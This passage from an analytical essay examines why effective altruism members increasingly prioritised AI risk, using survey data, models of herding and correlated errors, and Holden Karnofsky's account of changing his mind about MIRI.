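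Manski warns that researchers can use timing to detect influence, since followers need a while to see what others have done, only if they already know how long influence takes. In the studies he reviewed, some researchers assumed that people respond to their contemporaries, others assumed a lag of a few years and others a whole generation, typically without evidence. Researchers also have to know whom people look to. If they don't, they can't work it out from behaviour or tell whether any influence exists.

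When members have different evidence, the two groups look quite different, but only to an observer who knows what evidence each person had. If someone's own evidence supports a probability ten percentage points above the average, their belief will be ten points above the average in the group that ignores others, but only two points above it in the group that follows others.

Economists who study financial markets can measure whether fund managers buy the same shares more often than chance would explain. But *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2012) points out that the managers may all be reacting to the same announcement. Herding means trading against one's own private information, which nobody has data on.

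Cipriani and Guarino filled the gap with a detailed model of how traders and dealers behave, which they fitted to a year of trading in one American company, Ashland Inc. On days when some traders had private information, on average about 2% of those traders bought against it and about 4% sold against it. Such estimates depend heavily on the model. Cipriani and Guarino allowed for informed traders making mistakes and estimated that 19% of trading was based on private information. An older method, which assumed that informed traders are never wrong, would have given 9% from the same data. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a trade-off that Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

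According to Romano, early market studies may have understated herding because they grouped together traders who were too different from one another. When researchers sorted mutual fund managers by investment strategy, they found stronger signs of herding. A survey average for all of effective altruism could likewise hide herding among students or among the staff of a few organisations.

Manski concludes that researchers need experiments and people's own accounts of why they behave as they do. Nobody can rerun the history of effective altruism with different first movers, so researchers must rely mainly on the accounts. This makes the movement easier to study than a stock market, because its members often publish their beliefs, their reasons and the names of people they trust.

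Such accounts depend on what people are asked. Van den Bulte and Lilien reproduce the answers of 87 of the Illinois doctors about where they got information on tetracycline. A drug company's sales representative was the first source for 52% of them, but the last source before adopting for only 5%. Colleagues were the first source for only 10% and the last for 28%, more than any other source. A member of effective altruism may similarly have heard about AI risk from a book and made up her mind after talking to friends, so asking her only where she first heard of it would not reveal her friends' influence.

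### How many opinions the agreement is worth

An outsider can apply the earlier formula for correlated errors without knowing how a group came to agree. It comes from comparing two averages. If *n* people's errors each have variance *σ*² and any two of them have correlation *ρ*, the error of the average has variance

*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

The average of *m* fully independent estimates would have an error variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

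*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). At *ρ* = 0.3, 100 people count as about 3.3 independent people (100/30.7). Adding thousands more would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Ten people whose errors were unrelated would count for about three times as much as the 100.

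The formula assumes that people are estimating a number, that their errors are equally large and average out to zero, and that any two people's errors are equally correlated. If the correlations differ, their average still gives the right answer for a simple average of everyone's estimates, but an outsider may be able to combine the estimates more accurately. Suppose 90 people all hold one person's estimate and ten others work alone. The formula gives an effective number of only about 1.2, because the shared estimate makes up 90% of the simple average. An outsider who knows who copied whom can count the 90 as one estimate, which leaves 11 independent estimates.

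The correlation also has to be between people's errors, not their opinions, because two excellent forecasters will agree most of the time just by both usually being close to the truth. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated* cites studies that found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Nobody can measure *ρ* directly for estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, because errors become visible only when the outcome is known. The figure of 0.3 is a modest value chosen for illustration.

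People's opinions can be highly correlated even if nobody copies anyone else. In Broomell and Budescu's model, judges see the same pieces of information, combine them and add some random error. Two judges might never meet but both weigh every piece equally. If the variance of each judge's random error is a quarter of the variance of the judgement they would reach without it, their opinions have a correlation of 0.8. Shared reading can therefore reduce the effective number as much as copying does, so a low effective number doesn't show which of the two happened.

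### Five signatures

A signature is an observable pattern that is more likely under one explanation than another. The table shows what each of the six explanations predicts for five patterns that the movement has left some record of.

| Explanation | Order of movement and stated reasons | Concentration of deference | Switching or turnover | Changed arguments and shocks | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
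| Separate weighing | People move at different times, for varied and detailed reasons | Low | Existing members switch | Confidence falls when arguments weaken and rises when they improve | Those who study the question tend to move too |
| Common evidence | Many move soon after a public event and cite it | Low | Existing members switch | Beliefs follow events in both directions | Those who see the same events move at about the same time |
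| Warranted deference | Better-informed people move first, and followers name them | High, on people with relevant knowledge | Existing members switch | Followers move when the people they trust do | Other well-informed people tend to agree |
| Herding | Early movers need not know more, and later ones cite the consensus or repeat its reasons | High once chains are traced back, even if people name many sources | Existing members switch | A cascade breaks easily, while naive herding resists correction | Those who don't watch the group stay put |
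| Selection | Newcomers arrive already convinced | No clear prediction | Turnover, with little change among those who stay | The average changes as people join and leave | No clear prediction |
| Money, jobs and status | Movement follows grants and job openings | High, on funders and employers | Both, because jobs change minds and attract believers | Beliefs follow funding more than arguments | Those with nothing to gain stay put |

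Rational cascades are fragile and should collapse in response to bad news, while naive herds should not react. The two need to be treated as separate explanations when assessing reactions to bad news, because otherwise either outcome could be claimed as support for herding.

Warranted deference and herding also look much alike. In both, a few people have a great deal of influence, and their followers may be unable to defend the view in detail. The two differ in whether the influential people know more than their followers, and in whether the followers realise how few people they are relying on.

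### Weighing a signature

Each signature changes the odds between two explanations. Suppose 200 communities changed their beliefs, 100 because of common evidence and 100 because of herding. Outsiders also changed their beliefs in 60 of the common-evidence cases and 20 of the herding cases. An observer who starts at even odds and learns that outsiders changed their beliefs should favour common evidence by 60 to 20, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If outsiders did not change theirs, the odds are 80 to 40, or 2 to 1, in favour of herding. So anyone who counts a change among outsiders as support for common evidence must also count the absence of one as support for herding.

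Now suppose members name a particular public event as their reason in 60 of the common-evidence communities and 30 of the herding ones. Seeing this signature on its own doubles the odds of common evidence. An observer who has seen both signatures might multiply 3 by 2 and get odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

That would be a mistake if one thing tends to produce both signatures. A widely reported event changes outsiders' views, and it also gives members a respectable reason to cite even if they were really following their friends. If both signatures appear together in 54 of the common-evidence communities and 15 of the herding ones, the correct odds are 54 to 15, or 3.6 to 1, which is a 78% probability of common evidence. Once the observer knows that outsiders changed their views, the members' stated reasons multiply the odds by only 1.2.

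The error grows with the number of signatures. Five independent signatures that each doubled the odds would take an observer from even odds to 32 to 1, or 97%. If all five came from a single underlying fact, the correct odds would be 2 to 1, or 67%. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies the same problem for a decision maker who consults several experts and knows that they share some information.

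In effective altruism, the order in which people moved toward AI risk overlaps heavily with how concentrated deference is, because those who spoke first have had the most time to gather followers. Whether existing members switched or newcomers replaced them comes from different data and overlaps less with the rest. Nobody has a sample of 200 communities with known causes, so any factor assigned to the real case is a judgement. Factors of two or three are easier to defend than factors of twenty.

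### Which results would count

An investigator who decides what a result means only after seeing it can make almost anything fit. Choosing rough thresholds beforehand makes that harder.

The turnover explanation is the easiest to state precisely. Turnover is the main cause if members who stayed throughout account for less than a quarter of the rise in support for prioritizing AI risk, and a minor cause if they account for more than three quarters. If their share is in between, turnover and changes of mind both contributed substantially. The best data follow the same people over time, because two surveys of different people can't show whether anyone changed their mind, even if support rose a lot between them.

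The explanation that people weighed the evidence separately is best supported, as far as timing and stated reasons go, by people who had publicly doubted the case for AI risk, changed their minds before their friends and funders did, and gave reasons specific enough for others to check. A change of mind that follows a grant or a job offer is only weak evidence that money, jobs or status caused it, since people also apply for work they already believe in. A written change of mind well before the offer is evidence against that explanation. If many members repeat the same few reasons, they could be responding to the same evidence about as easily as herding.

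If members who report deferring mostly name the same few people, that would favor both warranted deference and herding over separate weighing. For deference to be warranted, those people should also have relevant knowledge or a good forecasting record, and should have reached their views at least partly independently of one another. Evidence that members overestimate how many people have checked the arguments would favor naive herding.

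When critics weaken one of the original arguments, people who weigh evidence should lose some confidence unless new reasons of similar strength appear at about the same time. If confidence doesn't fall and no such reasons appear, that favours either naive herding or the influence of money, jobs and status. If confidence falls and then recovers as new evidence arrives, that favours separate weighing or common evidence. If support collapses after a minor setback, a rational cascade is the most likely explanation.

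Outsiders' views help test these explanations only if the outsiders have looked at the question and do not belong to the movement, work for it or receive funding from it. If such people became more worried about AI risk at about the same time as members did, common evidence becomes much more plausible and herding less so. If they examined the same arguments and were not persuaded, separate weighing and common evidence both become less plausible, though by a smaller amount if the outsiders had their own reasons to dismiss the risk, as employees of an AI company might. Outsiders who became worried in 2023 are poor evidence about why members changed their minds in 2015.

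## How far members' priorities moved, and how much was changed membership

The longest record of members' opinions is the EA Survey, which volunteers first ran in 2014 and researchers have repeated every year or two since. Because nobody has a list of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample, the organisers advertise the survey through newsletters, websites and local groups, and anyone who sees it can answer. Results can therefore differ between two waves because members changed their minds, because the membership changed, or because different people saw the advertisement.

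*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Hurford, Reese and colleagues) counted 813 people who considered themselves part of the movement. Respondents could choose as many causes as they liked, and 579 (71%) supported poverty while 332 (41%) supported AI risk. The figure for AI risk is probably too high for the movement as a whole, because the organisers advertised on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where AI risk had long been a favourite subject, but not on the websites of GiveWell, 80,000 Hours or Giving What We Can. Perhaps as a result, 31% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, compared with 20% in *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, which included almost three times as many members.

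Since 2015 the organisers have used a five-point scale, with small changes of wording. Respondents rate each cause as deserving no resources, some resources, or significant resources but less than the top priorities, or as being a near-top priority or a top priority. They can choose more than one top priority, and in 2019 about one in six of those who chose any chose more than one.

| Wave | AI risk | Global poverty and health |
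|---|---|---|
| 2014 (813 people) | 41% supported it | 71% supported it |
| 2015 (2,352) | About 16% wanted no resources for it | 37% top priority |
| 2017 (about 1,470) | 16% top priority, about 45% top or near-top | 41% top priority |
| 2018 (2,455) | Between 31% and 48% top or near-top | 65% top or near-top |
| 2019 (at least 1,944) | Between 44% and 49% top or near-top | 62% top or near-top |
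| 2020 | Joint second by average rating | Highest average rating |
| 2022 (about 3,000) | Average rating about level with poverty | Average rating about level with AI risk |
| 2024 (about 1,850) | 35% top priority, about 70% top or near-top | 30% top priority, about 70% top or near-top |

The table mixes several measures because the published reports do. *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (McCormick, 2017) gives 62.7% for the San Francisco Bay Area and 44.6% for everywhere else. Bay Area residents were less than 4% of the sample, so the overall figure for 2017 must have been close to the 45% in the table. McCormick also found that strong opposition was fading, since only about 6% of respondents in 2017 wanted no resources to go to AI risk.

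### A rise without a consensus

The share of respondents who rated AI risk a top priority roughly doubled between 2017 and 2024, from 16% to 35%. It is fair to call that rapid, but the average rating rose gradually over the whole series, not in a sudden rush. The share who rated AI risk a top or near-top priority hardly changed between 2017 and 2019, then rose by more than 20 percentage points over the next five years.

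Most of this broad support came several years after 80,000 Hours, a leading adviser, began ranking AI risk first in 2016. AI risk had caught up with poverty by the survey wave of November and December 2022, which opened before the public release of ChatGPT. Members who followed machine learning closely had already seen a good deal of progress by then, but the general public's alarm in 2023 came too late to explain why the two causes were level.

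"Convergence" describes the change much less accurately. In 2024 the organisers also asked how the movement should divide its resources. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize* reports that the average respondent gave 36.6% to near-term causes that help humans, 35.0% to longtermist causes and 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals. About three in ten respondents did not rate AI risk as a top or near-top priority. Ratings of animal welfare rose over the same decade, so members were not simply abandoning other causes for AI.

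In 2024, respondents who rated AI risk highly gave almost twice as large a share to longtermist causes as those who rated it low. There is therefore little sign that the longtermist share understates support for AI work, as it could if the many people who now expect dangerous AI within their own lifetimes had counted AI as a near-term cause.

Members were just as divided in earlier waves. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* that in 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, while 37% disagreed. More people agreed somewhat or disagreed somewhat than chose the middle. In a smaller survey of about 600 members a year later, the average respondent gave 29.7% of resources to global health and development, 23.8% to farmed and wild animals combined, and 23.2% to AI risk.

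Highly engaged members agree with one another more than less engaged members do, though still not very closely. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged members gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes and 13% only to near-term human causes, compared with 26% and 31% of less engaged members. But even in 2024, highly engaged respondents on average gave longtermist causes only 38.9% of resources. If a cascade or a naive herd formed around AI risk, it included only part of the movement, and the best place to look for it is among the most involved members.

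### Surveys of leaders

Some of the movement's leaders have also answered surveys, and they lean further toward AI risk than members do. Elsey and Moss compared the 600 members' preferred allocations with those of people who attended the 2019 Leaders' Forum, an invitation-only meeting. Members wanted more to go to global health and farmed animals than the leaders did, and less to AI and other existential risks. The leaders' survey was four years earlier, and members' ratings of AI risk were rising in the meantime, so the gap in 2019 was probably wider.

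Knowing more about the question may only partly explain why some people care more about AI. One reader of Elsey and Moss's report objected that the causation partly runs the other way, because the organisers had historically not invited people who promote global health and development.

A commenter on another survey, *Survey of leaders in the EA community*, sorted its respondents by employer. Of the 31 people with an affiliation, 12 worked at organisations focused on the far future and three at organisations focused on poverty. Most of the rest worked at organisations that cover several causes, such as Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. GiveWell had two people on the list, and only one of them filled in the section on causes. A survey like this shows what an influential group thinks, but its average depends mostly on whom the organisers chose to ask.

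### How support can rise when nobody changes their mind

Membership surveys have a similar weakness. People choose whether to be members, so the share who put AI risk first can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 10% of a movement's 1,000 members put AI risk first. If 300 of the others leave, the share rises to 14% (100 of 700). If 500 people then join, and 40% of them already put AI risk first, the share reaches 25% (300 of 1,200).

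A researcher who followed individual members of this movement would find that none had switched causes, and members who were asked would truthfully say the same. The researcher would also find that 40% of newcomers favored AI risk, compared with 14% of veterans.

The real movement differs from this one on all three counts, at least in the years up to 2019.

### Members who changed their minds

The most direct evidence comes from *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017), which used scrambled email addresses to match 184 people who had answered both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Of these, 36 raised AI risk to a top or near-top priority and seven lowered it from that level, a net gain of 16 percentage points in two years among people who stayed. If moves in the two directions had been equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur about one time in 100,000.

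The same people showed a less decisive shift in which cause they thought should be the top priority. Twenty-four came to put AI risk first and 13 stopped doing so, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in ten. Eleven came to put poverty first and 35 stopped doing so, though many of those 35 still rated it near the top.

Older members were also more likely than newcomers to prioritise AI risk, the reverse of the pattern in the imaginary movement. In 2017, about half of the respondents who had learned of effective altruism by 2013 rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, compared with a smaller share of those who had learned of it later. Newcomers therefore lowered the average. Unless many sceptics left, changes of mind among members who stayed must account for more than three quarters of any rise between 2015 and 2017, so turnover was a minor cause in those years.

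The 184 may not be representative of members as a whole. They were about 8% of the people who answered in 2015, and anyone who fills in a long survey twice is probably more committed than the typical member. The sample also could not include people who left between the two surveys.

The 2019 wave covers more people but relies on respondents' memory of their earlier priorities. Rethink Charity asked respondents whether they now prioritized a different cause from the one they had prioritized when they first became involved, and 42% of the 1,944 who answered said they did. Of those who had changed, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. The organizers also required everyone to choose a single broad cause, and 53% of those who had changed chose the long-term future.

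About 22% of all respondents (53% of 42%) had therefore changed cause and now favoured the long-term future. Another 18% or so had always favoured it, so converts were slightly more than half of the longtermists. By contrast, 84% of those who prioritised global poverty had done so from the beginning.

Some people had also moved away from longtermist causes. Since 68% of the changers had started with poverty or climate change, at most 32% of them, or about 13% of all respondents, had started with a longtermist cause. Another 18% of respondents had been longtermists throughout, so roughly 18% to 32% favoured the long-term future when they joined. By 2019, 41% did. Changes of mind had therefore raised support among these people by roughly 9 to 22 percentage points.

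The shift was substantial, but it was toward longtermist causes in general. More people who had started with poverty or animal welfare moved to AI risk than to any other single cause, but most moved to other causes. Their memories may also be unreliable, since someone who now works on AI may forget how seriously they took it at the start.

The switching data also don't show why members changed their minds. They are evidence that turnover doesn't explain the whole shift, but they don't help decide among the other five explanations.

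### Engagement, LessWrong and career coaching

More engaged members tend to support work on AI risk more strongly. In 2024, engagement was the best available predictor of members' priorities, well ahead of age, gender or student status. The obvious explanation is that people learn more about AI risk as they spend time in the movement and are gradually persuaded that it should be a priority.

But time in the movement is a poor proxy for engagement. In the 2020 data, more engaged members were more longtermist than less engaged members who had joined in the same year. Among people with similar engagement, how long ago they had joined made little difference, except in the most engaged group, where those who had been in the movement longest were clearly less favourable to near-term causes. That could be because supporters of those causes had dropped out, though it would be strange for them to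 drop out only from the most engaged group.

Engagement could be changing people's minds. Equally, members who accept the case for AI risk could be finding jobs, conferences and friends in the movement, while those who reject it never become very involved. The reader who criticised the Leaders' Forum also suspected that the measure of engagement was skewed, because it ranks working at an effective altruist organisation above donating throughout a career elsewhere. The survey team answered that the pattern holds for other measures. Even people who had taken Giving What We Can's pledge, a promise to donate traditionally associated with an interest in poverty, leaned toward longtermist causes more than other respondents did.

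The share of respondents who were highly engaged rose from 44% in 2019 to 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022, which could in principle explain the trend. By Elsey and Moss's figures, 47% of the highly engaged and 26% of the less engaged gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes in 2022, which works out at about 38% overall. With the same mix of engagement as in 2019, the overall figure would have been about 35%. The change in engagement therefore adds only two or three percentage points, and ratings of AI risk rose within both groups.

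In the 2019 data, the odds of giving AI risk the highest rating were 2.5 times as high for LessWrong members as for otherwise similar non-members (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4). Members were also about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future as their single broad cause. People who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely to choose it, although the interval runs from 7 to 23 points.

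Coaching from 80,000 Hours may persuade people to prioritize AI risk, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to ask for coaching, and both can be true of the same person. Rethink Charity warns that its statistical models explained only between 2% and 15% of the differences in members' priorities. Members who had joined through 80,000 Hours were more likely to prioritize AI risk, while those who had joined through Giving What We Can were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose global poverty. As 80,000 Hours brought in more of the new members, the average would have shifted toward AI risk even if the organization had never changed anyone's opinion.

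The Bay Area raises the same problem. People who work on AI move there for the jobs, which would explain much of the 18-point gap in 2017. But the forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks the move itself changes people. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he complains that people who relocate tend to become more worried about AI, and that local leaders treat high estimates of the danger as a mark of rationality. Taking people out of their normal surroundings makes them receptive to unusual ideas, whether or not the ideas are true.

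Sempere's evidence is personal and comes partly from a summer camp on rationality. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Bay Area group that ran workshops on clear thinking, organised the camp until 2019. Sempere quotes one of the center's co-founders, who said after leaving that the workshops had a mostly hidden purpose of making people afraid of AI risk and possibly recruiting them to projects like MIRI's. Sempere does not necessarily expect the experience to generalise, and adds that the camp has since separated from the center and tried to fix these problems.

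### Who joins and who leaves

Many members joined partly because of the causes the movement worked on. Elsey and Moss asked people whether they would have become involved if the movement had not been significantly engaged with the causes that most interested them at the time. While 57% thought they at least probably would have, 32% thought they probably would not have. A movement that talks mostly about AI will therefore attract somewhat different people from one that talks mostly about malaria.

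Recruitment also costs money. A commenter on the same report cited an estimate that Open Philanthropy provides 72% of the funding for building the movement, most of it for longtermist work, and found it unsurprising that a well-funded area has many adherents. David Moss replied that extra spending probably brings diminishing returns. He guessed that much of the influence comes from prominent members' endorsements, which don't depend entirely on money.

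There is also evidence that people with other priorities were more likely to leave. In the 2019 survey, people whose interest had declined over the past year gave a difference in cause preferences as their second most common reason. It was again among the most common reasons in 2020. Supporters of longtermism were also more satisfied with the community than others. One member wrote that many acquaintances had drifted away because the movement seemed to be replacing concrete good with speculation. The surveys probably understate these departures, because people who have left for good seldom answer them.

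The totals from the later waves cannot rule out a large effect from such departures. About 3,000 people rated causes in 2022 and about 1,850 in 2024, a period that included the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor. About 70% of the 2024 respondents, or roughly 1,300 people, rated AI risk a top or near-top priority. If the same 1,300 had given that rating in 2022 and everyone who dropped out by 2024 had been a sceptic, the share would have risen from 43% to 70% without anyone changing their mind. Nothing so extreme happened, since AI risk was already level with poverty in 2022, and a drop in responses does not necessarily mean that the movement shrank.

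Up to 2019, much of the rise, and probably most of it, came from members changing their minds, judging by the 184 matched respondents and the many longtermists who had started with other causes. Support grew fastest after 2019, but the published reports for 2020, 2022 and 2024 compare different groups of people. Those reports show that higher engagement among respondents explains little of the trend, but they do not show how much of it turnover explains. The survey team could estimate that more closely by matching respondents across the later waves, as Hurford and Barnett did for the earlier ones.

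### Who keeps studying the arguments

Selection can also occur among people who never join or leave a group. Believers in AI risk sometimes say that most people who have studied the arguments find them convincing. Philip Trammell, the economist who wrote *Ingroup deference*, explained in the blog post *But have they engaged with the arguments?* why that may prove very little. Studying a long case takes effort, and people who find it implausible early on have little reason to continue, so those who finish are disproportionately people who were inclined to agree.

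If 1,600 people start reading a four-step argument, and at each step half of those still reading find it unconvincing and stop, 100 people will finish, all of whom accept the conclusion. They can truthfully say that everyone who has read the whole argument agrees with it, although 1,500 of those who started were unconvinced. The 100 would be just as unanimous if the conclusion were false, as long as each step seemed plausible to half of its readers.

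Their unanimity is therefore not evidence, but the number who dropped out is some evidence, because fewer readers should give up on a better case. If only a fifth had stopped at each step, about 655 people would have finished. But outsiders rarely hear how many people started reading and gave up, because those people move on to other things.

Readers debated Trammell's post on LessWrong. An obvious reply to the post is that people also learn by studying. In most subjects we trust those who have studied longest, even though they chose the subject because it appealed to them. Geologists' interest in rocks, for example, is no reason to doubt their estimate of the Earth's age. Someone who gave up on AI risk after ten minutes hasn't seen the later steps of the argument, so their opinion deserves little weight.

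Both effects can operate in one group. Suppose that 1,000 people hear about AI risk, and 200 are inclined to think it is serious while 800 are inclined to doubt it. Of the 200, 150 go on to study the question properly, but only 50 of the 800 do. So 75% of the students agree that the risk is serious before they have learned anything. If studying then changes the minds of 30 of the 50 doubters and none of the 150 believers, agreement rises to 90%.

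An outsider who hears only the 90% figure cannot tell how much of it comes from study. It is more useful to know that 30 of the 50 doubters changed their minds and none of the 150 believers did. Even this evidence is imperfect, because doubters who keep reading are probably more open to persuasion than those who stop. The best evidence would come from people who studied the question for a reason unrelated to their first opinion of it, such as an assignment from an employer.

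The link between engagement and AI risk in the surveys has the same problem. Highly engaged members have generally read more about AI, and they rate AI risk higher. The reading may have persuaded them, or the people it didn't persuade may have read less and become less involved. A single survey would give the same result in both cases. The matched respondents are better evidence because their answers show individuals moving toward AI risk over two years. But they had all stayed interested enough to answer again, so this group also leaves out the people who lost interest.

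### Which arguments get written down

Sempere's concern is that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into looking for arguments that it isn't. If 50 people work full-time on one side of a question and five on the other, and each finds one good argument a year, a fair-minded reader will soon know ten times as many good arguments for the first side, even if both sides have equal merit.

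Another member of Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, compared the situation with Christian theology. Full-time defenders of Christianity greatly outnumber full-time critics, so they have answers ready for every common objection, while most opponents have never heard the best arguments for belief. The defenders sincerely feel that they are winning. The forecaster added that anyone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is less than one in a million will probably not make a career of dissenting within the field.

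The potential critics include neuroscientists who doubt that larger neural networks will be enough, engineers who think progress is slow, and policy specialists who expect things to turn out safe by default. The colleague expected that if someone pressed these people for their reasons today, most of their answers would be weak and believers would have good rebuttals. The critics might do much better after years of work on the same arguments, but few of them have any reason to do that work.

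Persuading people one at a time makes the imbalance worse. Sempere has heard enthusiasts say that every newcomer has their own peculiar reasons for rejecting the danger, so each can be convinced, but only in individual conversation. In such a conversation, the believer usually wins, because they can draw on everything the community has worked out, while the newcomer has only a few objections of their own. Nobody collects all the newcomers' objections and weighs them together.

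Even members who defer to nobody and carefully read everything available can make highly correlated errors, because the available material is lopsided. Their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence that they are right. In the surveys, they would appear as people who had changed their minds for good reasons.

There are decent replies. Critics of AI risk have had decades to make their case, and many have tried, though often in an opinion column or a short conversation rather than through years of research. Strong arguments would also pile up on one side if that side were right. The Samotsvety discussion includes this concession, using the example of evolution, whose defenders built up an equally one-sided stock of answers to creationists and were correct. A scientific theory that contradicts accepted opinion would also fail this test in its early stages.

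Sempere treats this as a reason to discount estimates of AI risk, but still considers the risk important. He puts the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction at around 10% and thinks estimates of 70% or 80% are probably mistaken. A discount of that size would lower many members' stated confidence but leave AI risk among their top priorities.

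## When leading people and organisations moved, and the reasons they gave

Holden Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007, argued against supporting MIRI in 2012, and made AI a major priority at Open Philanthropy in 2016. He had co-founded GiveWell, and few people in effective altruism had more influence over where money went. He explained his change of mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal document he made public in September 2016.

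Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few individuals great weight in choosing its causes, so one person's change of mind could redirect a lot of money. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a shorter version of the same account, Karnofsky (2016) said his own move from sceptic to advocate was a major factor in the decision to work on AI risk.

### A sceptic who looked for endorsements

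As Karnofsky remembers it, he found the subject fascinating from the start. He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and saw no particular reason to assume its goals would match human values. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, so he looked at who else believed them. Almost nobody with relevant expertise had endorsed MIRI, and many of the people he spoke to found its views silly. He assumed that ideas with so little support probably didn't deserve more, and that the right experts would have strong objections if anyone asked them.

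Karnofsky's independent impression was therefore mildly favourable, but his all-things-considered belief was not. He set aside arguments he found plausible because other people had apparently rejected them. This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which Carol adopts a treatment despite her own unfavourable signal.

Karnofsky's writing from the time supports this memory. In a GiveWell (2010) post, he called AI's risks and upsides "enormous" and regretted that many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was a strong opportunity for donors. He debated the question with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn in May 2011 (GiveWell, 2011). Tallinn cited a talk in which Google's lead developer of AGI urged others in the field to listen to Yudkowsky. Karnofsky had therefore heard of at least one endorsement from a relevant expert, but it did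 not persuade him.

Karnofsky began to spend more time on MIRI that year. He isn't entirely sure why, but GiveWell was starting to consider charities without a proven record, and donors were asking him about MIRI more often. In May 2012 he published a long criticism of MIRI on LessWrong, with three main objections.

One of Karnofsky's objections was that MIRI's plan was too dangerous even if it went well. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even after imagining that MIRI had designed an AGI with goals it believed to be safe and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

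He also thought that MIRI had overlooked a safer kind of AI. MIRI assumed that an AGI would be an "agent", which acts in the world to achieve a goal. Karnofsky contrasted this with a "tool" such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the user to decide whether to take it. Nearly all software worked this way, so he expected AGI to do the same. Because MIRI concentrated on agents, he thought its work was more likely to increase the danger than to reduce it, if it had any effect at all.

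Finally, MIRI's scenario required many uncertain things to be true at once. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

The rest of the post was about MIRI as an organisation. MIRI had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that either the complaints were correct or MIRI had not answered them clearly in writing.

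Karnofsky still called work to reduce the risk of global catastrophes relatively promising for philanthropy, and planned to investigate it further. He also said his views would shift somewhat if the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil clearly stated that they agreed with MIRI's specific arguments. MIRI's supporters had mentioned both men, but he could find no public statement of agreement from either.

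By then he also guessed that computer scientists ignored MIRI because they had seen the problem with its assumption about agents. He was encouraged that his friends in technical fields often found the idea of a tool AI intuitive. But the experts' silence seemed to confirm his objection because he was using the objection to explain the silence. If he had guessed wrong about their reasons, he would have to give up much of his confidence in both the objection and the explanation.

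### What changed between 2013 and 2016

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013. He stayed in touch with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him asking Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that October who was doing what. He also met more people who worked on AI and machine learning. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues either had no interest in MIRI's questions or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, and that these colleagues had no concrete reasons for thinking the danger was unreal.

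His staff began a short investigation in January 2014. By June he was writing that the lack of activity on AI risk probably did not come from justified confidence that nothing needed doing. He had put his doubts about the experts' silence in writing before most people had a chance to read *Superintelligence*.

The reaction to the book was the most dramatic step. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of making an AI's goals match human values. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools and agents. Friends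 in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues could hardly have rejected them for good reasons years before.

Karnofsky could learn more from the book's reception than from the long silence before it. Busy researchers would have ignored MIRI whether or not they could refute it, but a bestseller gave them a reason to speak up. As a rough illustration, suppose he thought the odds were 3 to 1 that experts had a strong unpublished objection. Suppose also that the chance of his reading nothing convincing after the book came out was 20% if they had such an objection and 90% if they didn't. Reading nothing convincing would then multiply the odds by 0.2/0.9, which turns 3 to 1 into 2 to 3. The probability of a hidden objection would fall from 75% to 40%.

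In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with such risks, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy. Many researchers signed an open letter afterwards, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk committed $10 million to research. That March, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" but still ranked AI below biosecurity, partly because it was unsure how much was left for others to fund after Musk's commitment. Karnofsky later noted that the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of *Superintelligence*. He gave more weight to the absence of the strong objections he had expected, which he judged partly from what attendees told him.

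By early 2015 Karnofsky had concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. Over the rest of the year he changed his mind about timing. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2016, he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more (Karnofsky 2016). He meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Without that estimate, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but not such a high priority.

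### Arguments, other people's views and friends

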